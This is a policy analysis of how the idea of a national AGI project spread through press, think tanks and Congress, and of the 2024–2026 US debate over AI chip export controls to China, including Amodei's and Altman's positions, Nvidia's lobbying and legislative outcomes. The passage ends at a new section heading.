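Some press coverage gave the impression that Congress was already acting. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, presented the commission's advice to Congress as coming from Congress itself, although the article correctly described a commission. In *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development*, Valverde (2024) made the claim in the article as well, writing in the opening sentence that Congress was considering the programme. The Washington Times (2024) reported more accurately that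 a "congressionally chartered panel" was urging the government to act.

A post on X also got a smaller detail wrong. It said the commission wanted Congress and the Defense Department to fund the project, but the commission had asked Congress for the money and wanted the Defense Department to set priorities for suppliers. Users copied the post to two discussion forums, in one case under the title *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Someone who saw it in all three places might have thought that three people had read the report and understood it the same way.

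MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quoted the commission's definition of AGI as systems that would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the commission's published PDF uses "surpass". The reporter may have miscopied the word or quoted a different version of the text. If "usurp" appears in a later speech or memo, its writer probably did not take the definition from the PDF.

### "America's Superintelligence Project"

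The most substantial document to take up the recommendation was *America's Superintelligence Project*, written by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI and published in April 2025. Gladstone had warned about lab security in June 2024. The Harrises spent a year studying how the government could run and protect a superintelligence programme, and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and constitutional lawyers. They concluded that the United States would need new data centres with security built in from the start, less dependence on Chinese components, and a chain of command that kept any one person or small group from controlling the technology. They redacted parts of the published version.

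As evidence of growing demand for an AGI Manhattan Project, the paper linked on one page to the commission's report, Ivanka Trump's post and Aschenbrenner's essay. Although these came from a government body, a member of the president's family and a former OpenAI researcher, they represent at most two independent sources. Ivanka Trump was recommending Aschenbrenner's essay, so her post shows that his argument had spread but doesn't add another. The commission may have reached its view independently, or a commissioner may have heard about the essay, in which case there may be only one source.

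The paper also puts "Manhattan Project for AGI" in quotation marks when describing the recommendation, though the commission did not use those words. The phrase sounds more like Aschenbrenner's wording than the commission's own text does, so it makes the recommendation seem closer to his essay than it was.

Gladstone repeated the idea later, but it could also have been an earlier source of it. Its authors had been working on AI and national security since 2020, and they spoke to dozens of congressional offices during their year of research. Some of those conversations may have happened before the commission finished its report. There is no public record of them advising a commissioner, but there is none of Aschenbrenner doing so either.

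### Counting sources

A hypothetical example shows why the number of independent sources matters. Suppose a congressional aide thinks there is an even chance that the case for a national AGI project is sound, and that an informed person is twice as likely to endorse the project if the case is sound as if it is not. One endorsement moves her from even odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Three independent endorsements move her to 8 to 1, or 89%. If the second and third people were only repeating the first, she should have stayed at 67%, and counting them as independent would make her much too confident even if everything she read was true.

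The error grows when each new document becomes a source for the next. An aide who reads the commission's recommendation, and then reads in Gladstone's *America's Superintelligence Project* that there are "growing calls" for such a project, may take the second as confirmation of the first. But the recommendation is one of those calls, so she would be counting it twice. If she puts both in a memo and a senator quotes the memo at a hearing, the next researcher will find a senator who appears to agree with both documents.

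To avoid this, the aide has to ask what each author knew independently of the others, and the answer can differ from claim to claim in the same document. Gladstone's interviews with people who worked at the labs are new evidence about security there. On the growing demand for a national project, Gladstone mostly passed on what others had already said.

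## What AI company leaders argued about chip exports

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has pressed for keeping advanced chips out of China in nearly everything he has written for policymakers since October 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for clear export controls a few months earlier, but by August 2025 he doubted that they would work.

### The first appeals

Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, reported that Altman's Washington Post op-ed of 25 July 2024 called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and told readers they had to choose between democratic and authoritarian AI. Altman's request for clear export controls was mild, because a company planning data centres abroad would want clear rules even if it hoped for loose ones. He gave no date for AGI, so readers could not tell how soon the rules had to work.

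Three months later, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei set out a more aggressive plan, which he called an "entente strategy". He saw no reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to secure its own chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, then share the benefits with countries that supported it, much as the United States shared civilian nuclear technology under Atoms for Peace in the 1950s. Eventually its rivals would do better to stop competing and accept the same deal. Amodei described the plan as his "current guess", and most of the essay is about medicine, poverty and work.

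Chip controls became the main request in Amodei's op-ed with Matt Pottinger, which The Wall Street Journal published on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration. They expected that by 2027 AI would probably reach the level Amodei calls "powerful" and be able to finish tasks that would take people months or years, such as designing new weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *Trump Must Protect American AI From China* later quoted Pottinger's view that the first nations to build such systems would gain a strategic advantage. In response to the worry that China would make its own chips, Amodei and Pottinger wrote that Huawei's Ascend chips were much less capable than Nvidia's best, and that nobody had built a noteworthy cluster of them outside China, which suggested that Huawei was struggling to supply its home market.

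### The argument of "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"

Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% later that month, after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model it built R1 on. Restricting a Chinese company's access to chips looked pointless if it could get close to the best American models for that price, but Amodei replied within days that the controls mattered more than before.

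He began by guessing that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. His team had estimated 1.68-fold in 2020, but that counted only better algorithms, and he thought progress had sped up since.

His second premise was that developers spend the savings from cheaper training on smarter models, and that the largest training budgets keep growing. In his coding example, a model that solves 60% of tasks costs $100 million to train, and an invention that halves costs would bring that down to $50 million. A company with $100 million would still spend all of it, because better models are worth so much. It would train the model that used to cost $200 million, which on the same curve would solve about 66% of tasks.

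Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that companies would keep spending more on training until one of them built AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. He expected this to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to happen most likely in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would certainly have the chips, he wrote, but China could not make enough good ones in that time. Smuggling could not make up the shortfall, because smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. China would therefore need to buy chips legally, and Washington could stop those sales.

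Amodei argued that if China got millions of chips despite export controls, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both the United States and China. He thought China might then pull ahead, because it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and already had a large industrial base. If China didn't get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI. They might be able to make a temporary lead last by using their AI to build better AI. In a footnote, he said the aim was to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should still share the medical and economic benefits.

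### A worked example

Amodei did not estimate how long such a lead would last, but his figures can be used to estimate how far short of chips DeepSeek would be. He cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and put their cost at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, two million chips would cost $40 billion, which fits his "millions of chips" and "tens of billions of dollars". If DeepSeek needed two million chips, it would have one fortieth of them.

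Suppose an American company builds the first such system with two million chips, and the cost of matching it then falls fourfold a year:

| Years after the first system | Chips needed to match it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000,000 | $40 billion |
| 1 | 500,000 | $10 billion |
| 2 | 125,000 | $2.5 billion |
| 3 | about 31,000 | about $600 million |

A Chinese developer that never got more than 50,000 chips could match the system after about two years and eight months. By the third year, the chips would cost less than the amount Amodei thought smugglers could hide. The real delay might be longer, because part of the fourfold fall comes from better hardware, which a developer limited to old chips would not have. It might be shorter if China made or smuggled more chips.

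Even if export controls hold perfectly, they delay China by a few years. Whether that delay matters depends on how much an American company can use its AI to speed up research in that time. The company could be much further ahead by the third year, but if research speeds up only a little, China gets the same system a few years late.

### Which premises need short timelines

| Premise | Amodei's support for it | Does it need short timelines? |
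|---|---|---|
| The cost of a given ability falls every year | A guess of about fourfold a year | No |
| Developers spend the savings on better models | Smarter models are worth more than they cost | No |
| The first AI smarter than almost everyone will take millions of chips | The rising cost of the best models | No, though later developers will need fewer |
| Such AI will most likely arrive in 2026–2027 | He gives no derivation | This is the short timeline |
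| China cannot make enough good chips in time | Huawei's weaker chips and limited production | Yes |
| Smugglers cannot bring in enough | The difficulty of hiding $10 billion of trade | Partly, since small shipments add up over the years |
| A temporary lead could become lasting | AI can help to build better AI | No, but AI research has to speed up sharply |

The claim that export controls decide whether one side or two have powerful AI depends on powerful AI arriving soon. If it were 15 years away, China would have that long to improve its own chips, and a ban on American ones might make little difference by then.

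In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that refusing to sell China chips would be right even if powerful AI were much further off. He reasoned that China will build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, so American sales only give it a boost while it catches up. In another footnote, he wrote that controls could slow autocracies by no more than a few years, because on longer timescales they would make their own chips. The two footnotes are consistent, but the reasoning in the first shows only that selling chips helps a rival. An official who expects AGI in the 2040s could accept that and still reasonably decide that Nvidia's revenue was worth it.

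### How Altman and Amodei moved apart

The companies' differences became clearer in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls and government oversight of national security tests on AI models. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic also wanted the controls to cover the H20 and the limits on H100 imports to be stricter for "Tier 2" countries, which the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule had placed between close allies and adversaries. The worry was that Chinese companies could rent computing power from small data centres there without importing any chips.

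OpenAI also told the administration to use export controls to protect America's lead, but it saw other countries mainly as customers. It recommended a "commercial growth lens" to promote American AI abroad. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI wanted controls to restrict what China could get and also to help America in "winning diffusion", meaning that as much of the world as possible would build on American technology. Limiting chip sales to a Tier 2 country could protect the lead but also lose a customer, so OpenAI had a reason to want such limits loosened, while Anthropic wanted them tightened.

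By August 2025 Altman had doubts about controls on China too. "My instinct is that doesn't work," he told CNBC, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that export controls alone won't hold back*. He said Washington might restrict the wrong thing, or, as Windows Central quoted him, "maybe people build fabs [chip factories] or find other workarounds." He also thought China could probably build capacity for inference (running finished models) faster than the United States could.

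Altman's position had changed, but less than it appears. He had never asked for the ban on nearly all useful chips that Amodei wanted, and his doubt that controls would be enough was not a request to lift them. He returned to Washington in late July 2026 with a different priority. Axios reported that he was talking to the White House about tools the government could use to slow AI development in an emergency, and previewing OpenAI's next model. Its account of those meetings does not mention chips.

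### Amodei's case in 2026

At Davos in January 2026, as the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Amodei compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). He repeated the comparison six days later in "The Adolescence of Technology", where he joked that people who wanted the world to run on American chips were like someone who sold North Korea the weapons and then boasted that Boeing had made the casings.

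The essay also gave a new reason for wanting a lead. Amodei had mostly written about which countries would be stronger in the DeepSeek essay, but now he described the lead as a "buffer" that democracies could use to build powerful AI more carefully. He thought an agreement to slow AI down was hopeless because authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody could enforce it. He thought chip controls, however, could slow those countries without their consent. Aschenbrenner had made much the same case for a lead in 2024. This argument makes chip controls attractive to officials who worry about losing control of AI as well as to those who worry about China.

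In June 2026, Amodei argued for the coalition again in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries, and he called two bills before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. He credited export controls with much of America's lead. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

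The gap was much smaller than three years. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios, and its developer let anyone download the weights. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese models of this kind. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organised a letter supporting open weights. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not.

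Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He opposed such a ban on American users because it would do nothing about the model he feared most, one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. He again asked for an end to chip sales and a crackdown on smuggling, which he now called "rampant". He also wanted action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation needs far less compute than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies get round part of the chip ban.

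### The objection that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics say the export controls gave China a reason to build the industry Washington most wanted to hold back. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) argued that once Biden cut Chinese companies off from Western suppliers, they built their own integrated supply chain, and America lost control of the markets where it had blocked sales of its chips. Huang has made a similar case for selling the H20. Windows Central reported him as saying that it would be "a grave mistake" to let foreign chips become the world standard, and that Chinese customers would come to rely on companies such as Huawei.

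This argument has some merit. A Chinese data centre that can buy Nvidia chips has less reason to buy Huawei's, so the ban gives Huawei customers and money for research. Amodei replies that the Chinese government is determined to have its own chip industry and will support it whether or not Nvidia is selling. If he is right, the sales give China more computing power now without making it more dependent later. He also wants to keep chipmaking equipment out of China, which would make it harder for Huawei to produce enough chips to fill the extra orders.

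Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that China's best AI chips were falling further behind America's, largely because of the controls. That is evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that the controls have already backfired. But they could still backfire more slowly, since Huawei's factories and its share of the Chinese market could both grow even as its chips fell further behind Nvidia's.

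How much it matters that the controls send orders to Huawei depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2027, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in 2035 will be too late to affect who gets it first. If it arrives in 2040, the extra years of orders for Huawei could matter more than the chips Washington withheld. Someone who shares Amodei's forecast can therefore accept most of the critics' facts and still support the controls.

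### The objection that Chinese labs get by with less

Amodei's DeepSeek essay has a good answer to the version of this objection that was popular at the time. He argued that V3 was cheap because costs were falling across the industry. They had fallen fourfold over the year, and he judged V3 to be worse than the American models by about a factor of two on the cost curve, so an eightfold difference was normal. If an American model had cost $40 million, the trend would put a model like V3 at $5 million, and DeepSeek had reported about $6 million. He said only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

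The $6 million was the price of training one model. DeepSeek also needed chips for research, and its reported 50,000 chips had cost more than 150 times that amount. Amodei guessed that the big American companies had only two or three times as many chips, so DeepSeek was a poor example of a lab succeeding without them. He expected the next generation of data centres to widen the gap a great deal. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at a Georgetown research centre, also worried that people would draw the wrong lesson from DeepSeek. She told Fortune (2025) that Nvidia might use it to persuade Trump to drop the controls, which would be a "huge victory" for China.

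Kimi K3 is harder to explain away because the controls should have had more effect by 2026. Anthropic's July statement attributes the closeness of Chinese models partly to distillation, which Amodei said could bring them within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, the controls are leaving democracies a much smaller buffer than he had hoped for in January. In 2025 he hoped that controls would leave only the United States and its allies with powerful AI, at least for a while, but in July 2026 he argued instead that China could not build *more* powerful models than America without American chips.

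Amodei could reply that the US government never tried the policy he asked for. It kept allowing some chip sales, and smugglers supplied more. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have named limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. A country also needs chips to run a model after it has trained or copied one. Amodei's "country of geniuses" consists of millions of copies working at once, and a Chinese company with a twentieth of the chips could run roughly a twentieth as many copies of the same model. This is probably the best remaining argument for the controls, because distillation does not remove the need for chips to run models. Altman disagreed on this point because he thought China could build inference capacity quickly.

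### The authors' commercial interests

RealClearPolicy argued that selling chips to China was not bad for the country or for humanity, but "bad for Anthropic." Anthropic gains if Chinese competitors have less compute, and when chips are scarce, American buyers can get those that Nvidia cannot sell in China. A lot of money was at stake by August 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after investors had valued it at $965 billion in May (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

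Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or using fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Amodei replied that August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and spare smaller ones, for example by exempting developers with revenue below a certain level. That is a reasonable defence of his safety-testing proposals, which Sacks was attacking, but it doesn't apply to chip controls, which put most of the burden on Nvidia and on Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

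Amodei's position on open weights is better evidence. A ban on Chinese models would have removed cheap competitors from Anthropic's home market, but he rejected it in his July statement, partly because it would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal. But he published the statement only after people had pressed Anthropic to take a position, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). A company that wanted to appear principled could also have opposed a ban.

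Amodei has said that speaking out against government policy has not hurt Anthropic. In "The Adolescence of Technology" he wrote that many people had warned him it could bring unfavourable treatment, but that the company's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been speaking out. Given that rise, he cannot easily present his views on chips as a sacrifice.

Some people who don't run AI companies reached similar conclusions. Pottinger chairs the China programme at a Washington think tank, and Toner had left OpenAI's board after voting to fire Altman. Huang, the best-known opponent of the controls, has at least as large a financial stake as Amodei because Nvidia makes the chips. Discounting everyone with a financial stake would exclude the most vocal people on both sides without settling the debate over the controls.

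The conflict of interest matters most for claims that outsiders cannot check. An official can ask her agency's analysts how many chips Huawei makes, but she has to rely much more on Amodei for what Claude cost to train, how quickly costs are falling inside Anthropic, and how close the next models are to doing AI research on their own. His forecast of 2026 or 2027 rests largely on such knowledge, and it is the premise that makes the controls look most urgent.

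## How officials received the company leaders' case for chip controls

On 10 February 2026 Amodei met the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then spoke privately with Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat. Later that day Warren told reporters that she and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would introduce a bill banning the sale of certain AI chips to China. Axios gave Amodei some of the credit in its headline, *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

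Warren said she and Amodei had talked about "the importance of keeping high-tech chips here in the U.S." But she had already been asking for tighter controls for a year. She described her bill as a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee had approved three weeks earlier, and as a "re-work" of the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies fill American orders before exporting to China. Amodei may have encouraged her, or helped with the Republicans, but he did not give her the idea.

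The Republicans were less committal. Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Axios that Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed about chip sales to China but both wanted America to lead in AI. Thom Tillis of North Carolina said Amodei was right, but Tillis was talking about what should replace state AI laws if Congress overrode them. All three senators were responding to Amodei's visit, and Axios quoted none of them on his writing.

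### Letters to the administration

Members of Congress began asking for a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip at about the same time as Amodei. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Select Committee on China, made the request in a letter dated 29 January 2025, according to BusinessWorld's *Lawmakers urge Trump to consider new curbs on Nvidia chips*. They said DeepSeek had made "extensive use" of the H20. Amodei's DeepSeek essay came out the same week, so it had little time to influence the letter.

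On 3 February, Warren and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, asking him to restrict the H20, stop smuggling and strengthen the diffusion rule, the Biden administration's new limits on chip exports worldwide (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Amodei would have agreed with most of this, but the senators argued for it differently. They called DeepSeek "an export control failure" and blamed chip companies for lobbying to delay the rules, whereas he had argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with the industry trend. The letter's 13 footnotes are mostly to newspapers. It doesn't cite Amodei or Altman, or give a date for AGI.

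In a December 2025 Senate Banking Committee letter, Warren and six other Democratic senators protested against the sale of Nvidia's more powerful H200. The letter's footnotes cite only one opinion piece about the controls themselves, an August 2025 op-ed by Chris McGuire, a former US official who had worked on AI policy, and Oren Cass, the chief economist of American Compass. The senators used it, along with a news article, only to support the fact that DeepSeek's chief executive had called the ban on chip shipments his biggest problem. Their description of the larger stakes resembles the essays' language, but they were quoting a federal prosecutor in Texas. While announcing a smuggling case, the prosecutor had said that whoever controls the chips will control AI, and whoever controls AI "will control the future."

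Moolenaar also shows that an official could oppose chip sales without accepting Amodei's plan. In the summer of 2025, after objecting to the return of H20 sales, he proposed limiting China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*). He would allow some chip sales if they kept Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but Amodei thought that aim was hopeless.

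### The House hearing of 14 January 2026

Matt Pottinger, who wrote the January 2025 op-ed with Amodei, had the best opportunity to bring its argument to Congress when he testified at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". The day before, the administration had published its terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. According to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, China could receive no more than half as many chips as American customers bought, an outside laboratory had to test the chips first, and buyers could not use them for military purposes.

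The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the think tank where Pottinger worked, published his written testimony as *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). He asked members to imagine debating whether to sell China the technology that keeps American nuclear submarines quiet. He then attacked three "myths":

- China's chip industry was only "nanoseconds" behind. Huang had used the word about China's position in AI, after first saying that China would win. Pottinger quoted Chinese engineers who disagreed, including an Alibaba scientist who saw at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years.
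- Sales would make China "addicted" to American chips. A Chinese industry official had said only days earlier that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better". Beijing had set aside nearly $70 billion for its chipmakers in December, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014.
- America had already lost. Pottinger replied that it still designed the best chips and dominated cloud computing.

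In his testimony, Pottinger didn't repeat the op-ed's forecast that AI would probably be able to do months of human work by 2027. He instead cited McGuire's estimate that the best American chips would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by that year, up from five times. He said that "transformational capabilities" were beginning to emerge, but gave no date for AGI and did not mention Amodei or their op-ed. Members could therefore accept everything he said without expecting AGI soon. He may have thought that a comparison of chips would persuade those who doubted the forecast.

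Jon Finer, the principal deputy national security adviser under Biden, also supported the controls without relying on a forecast. In *Written Statement of Jon Finer* (2026), he called America's lead in computing power its most important remaining advantage in AI. As evidence that the controls were hurting China, he said Chinese officials had moved them to the top of their list of grievances, alongside Taiwan. He also warned against bargaining over the controls in trade talks. Finer had served in the administration that introduced them in October 2022, so his support didn't depend on essays from 2024 or 2025.

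Cass was the third witness. All three opposed the sales, MeriTalk reported. The White House's top technology adviser, however, defended the decision in the administration's first public testimony about it, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

Brian Mast of Florida, the committee's Republican chairman, made the remark closest to the essays. He said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026) that this was an unusual race because AI helps to improve other AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead." Amodei and Aschenbrenner had both argued that a lead could grow this way, and it is one of the few premises that distinguish their case from an ordinary argument about military technology. Mast may have got the idea from them, from his staff or from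 any of the companies that had briefed Congress. He gave no source in that passage, but said the committee had "worked hard to get smart" on AI.

Mast had introduced the OVERWATCH bill in December, after Trump approved the H200 sales, so the hearing did not prompt it. The bill gave the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees 30 days to review and possibly block export licences for advanced chips, according to *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*. Mast's committee approved it a week after the hearing. One source in that report thought a coordinated media campaign against the bill had improved its chances.

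### The record of decisions

The table compares the main chip decisions with what Amodei was asking for. Altman's 2024 request for clear controls was too general to tell whether most of these decisions met it.

| Date | Decision | With or against Amodei | What the record says about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the diffusion rule | With | The Amodei–Pottinger op-ed appeared only days earlier, too late to have prompted it |
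| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts H20 sales | With | Members of both parties had asked for this since January; no known credit to an essay |
| May 2025 | It withdraws the diffusion rule | Against | Nvidia and other technology companies had opposed the rule |
| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume, later for 15% of the revenue | Against | Press accounts credit Huang |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump approves H200 sales for a 25% cut | Against | Huang had lobbied for sales; critics also suspected a link to trade talks |
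| 21 January 2026 | A House committee approves OVERWATCH | With | Mast wrote it in response to the H200 decision |
| July 2026 | Senators add OVERWATCH to the annual defence bill | With | Banks secured it; Amodei had endorsed the bill in June |
| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts chips for overseas data centres | With | The Wall Street Journal linked it to a scandal around Huang |
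| 3 December 2026 | The Senate Banking chairman backs three chip measures for the defence bill | Partly with, since some H200 sales could continue | No known credit to an essay |

The H20 halt is the best candidate for influence on the executive branch, because Amodei had named the chip and Anthropic had repeated the request in March. But the administration took more than two months to act and seemed to change its mind during that time. In April, a Senate Banking Committee letter from Warren cited an NPR report that officials had dropped the restriction after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The halt went ahead that month and lasted until July. The administration would probably not have given up the policy after three months for a share of the revenue if the essay had persuaded anyone senior that keeping chips from China would decide who had powerful AI in 2027.

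Five Democratic senators objected to the July reversal in a letter to Lutnick, accusing the administration of using export controls as a bargaining chip in trade talks (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A separate letter against the sales said the matter was "not a question of trade." A White House spokesman dismissed the critics as Democrats and "irrelevant 'experts'", who he said had been silent when Biden let the same chips go to China (Neowin, *Top Senate Democrats raise alarms about selling AI chips to China*).

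### Sacks and the argument against a fast take-off

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, rejected the forecast behind the essays. His 9 August 2025 post on X, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), began "The Doomer narratives were wrong". He wrote that these narratives had predicted a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He said the opposite was happening, with the best models scoring about the same on tests, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and each model developing its own strengths. He allowed that this could change, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), but for now he liked having five American companies in close competition.

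The post matters for chip policy because in it Sacks disputed Amodei's view that a temporary lead could become a lasting one. If Sacks was right, a Chinese company that bought good chips would become just one more strong competitor, which the United States could accept in return for revenue and influence. In January 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee was therefore supporting a premise that Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had rejected five months earlier.

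Sacks declared the forecast wrong too soon. Aschenbrenner and Amodei had expected the sharp acceleration around 2026 or 2027, so close competition in August 2025 couldn't show that they were wrong. By September 2026 Amodei was reporting that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Sacks's other point, that no company had left the rest behind, held up better. It was still true in the summer of 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American ones. An official deciding on chip sales could fairly have seen that as a reason to doubt that a short lead would last.

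Sacks had a second argument that did not depend on forecasts. The administration said that selling China good American chips would discourage Huawei and others from trying to match them. Pottinger called this a "fantasy" at the January hearing.

He then attacked the people making the forecasts. In November 2025 he blamed public dislike of AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could cost America the AI race, according to Fortune (2026). An administration official who repeated Amodei's warnings would have been siding with people the president's own adviser was publicly attacking. That may have kept some officials who read the essays quiet, so their silence is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be that nobody in the administration agreed.

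### Nvidia's access

Anthropic and Nvidia lobbied Washington in the week before the H200 decision. On 2 December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI competition with China. The next day, Nvidia's Huang met separately with Trump and the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee (Fortune, 2025). He also pressed senators to remove a provision that would have made sales to China harder, according to The National (2025). Trump approved H200 sales to China five days later.

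The order of events does not prove that the meeting changed Trump's mind. He also wanted the 25%, and MeriTalk reported him as saying that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had responded well, so he may have wanted the goodwill too. But the evidence that Huang influenced these decisions is much stronger than the evidence that any essay did. The senators' December letter cited a July 2025 New York Times article headlined "How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China", and complained of Huang's "personal lobbying" and a donation towards Trump's new ballroom. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* later listed a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago and a trip to meet Xi. Warren was an opponent choosing the worst examples, but nobody has described Amodei having that kind of access to Trump.

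Nvidia also had an argument that suited the president. A spokesperson said that chip sales would have helped America win developers around the world and "win the AI race." Amodei cited the same race to argue for chip controls, so an official who talked about winning it in 2025 could have been drawing on either argument.

Anthropic's relations with the administration got worse in 2026. In June the administration imposed export controls on the company's newest models. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* reports that members of both parties were wary of the decision. Amodei's most receptive audience was in Congress, which could stop a chip sale only by passing a law.

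Nvidia also fought the chip provisions that senators had put into the defence bill. Mills reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) that in September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften them. Being in the defence bill gave the provisions a better chance of becoming law, because Congress passes one every year and a president who disliked them would have to veto the whole bill to stop them.

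### Why policy tightened at the end of 2026

By mid-November 2026, Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported suspicions that the former executive had ties to Chinese intelligence. Lawmakers were already worried about chips reaching China through other countries, and Megaspeed became their main example.

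On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its new rule, which requires licences to ship advanced chips for data centres to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from simply renting computing power there, a concern Anthropic had raised in March 2025. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule the latest sign of how the Huang affair was influencing the administration. But it also called the rule "long-awaited", so officials had probably drafted much of it before the scandal. The scandal can explain why the rule came out that month, but not who first suggested it.

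Nash reported in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026) that Huang was back in his job before the end of November, after Trump vouched for him. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Trump had called him twice while he was away. Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. So Huang still had influential friends in the White House, even as the Commerce Department tightened the rules on his products.

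Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had lost the support of the Senate Banking Committee. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, opened the hearing by saying that there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Scott cited smuggling, sales through third countries and Chinese developers' remote use of American chips as reasons to act. Huang admitted that he believed smuggling was happening, but said Nvidia had followed the rules. Scott signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time that same day (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

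Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to go into the defence bill, according to Faisal in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). They would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. The version the House committee approved in January had set the ban at two years. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the bill, and the administration was still allowing H200 sales case by case.

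## "AI 2027" and Vice President Vance

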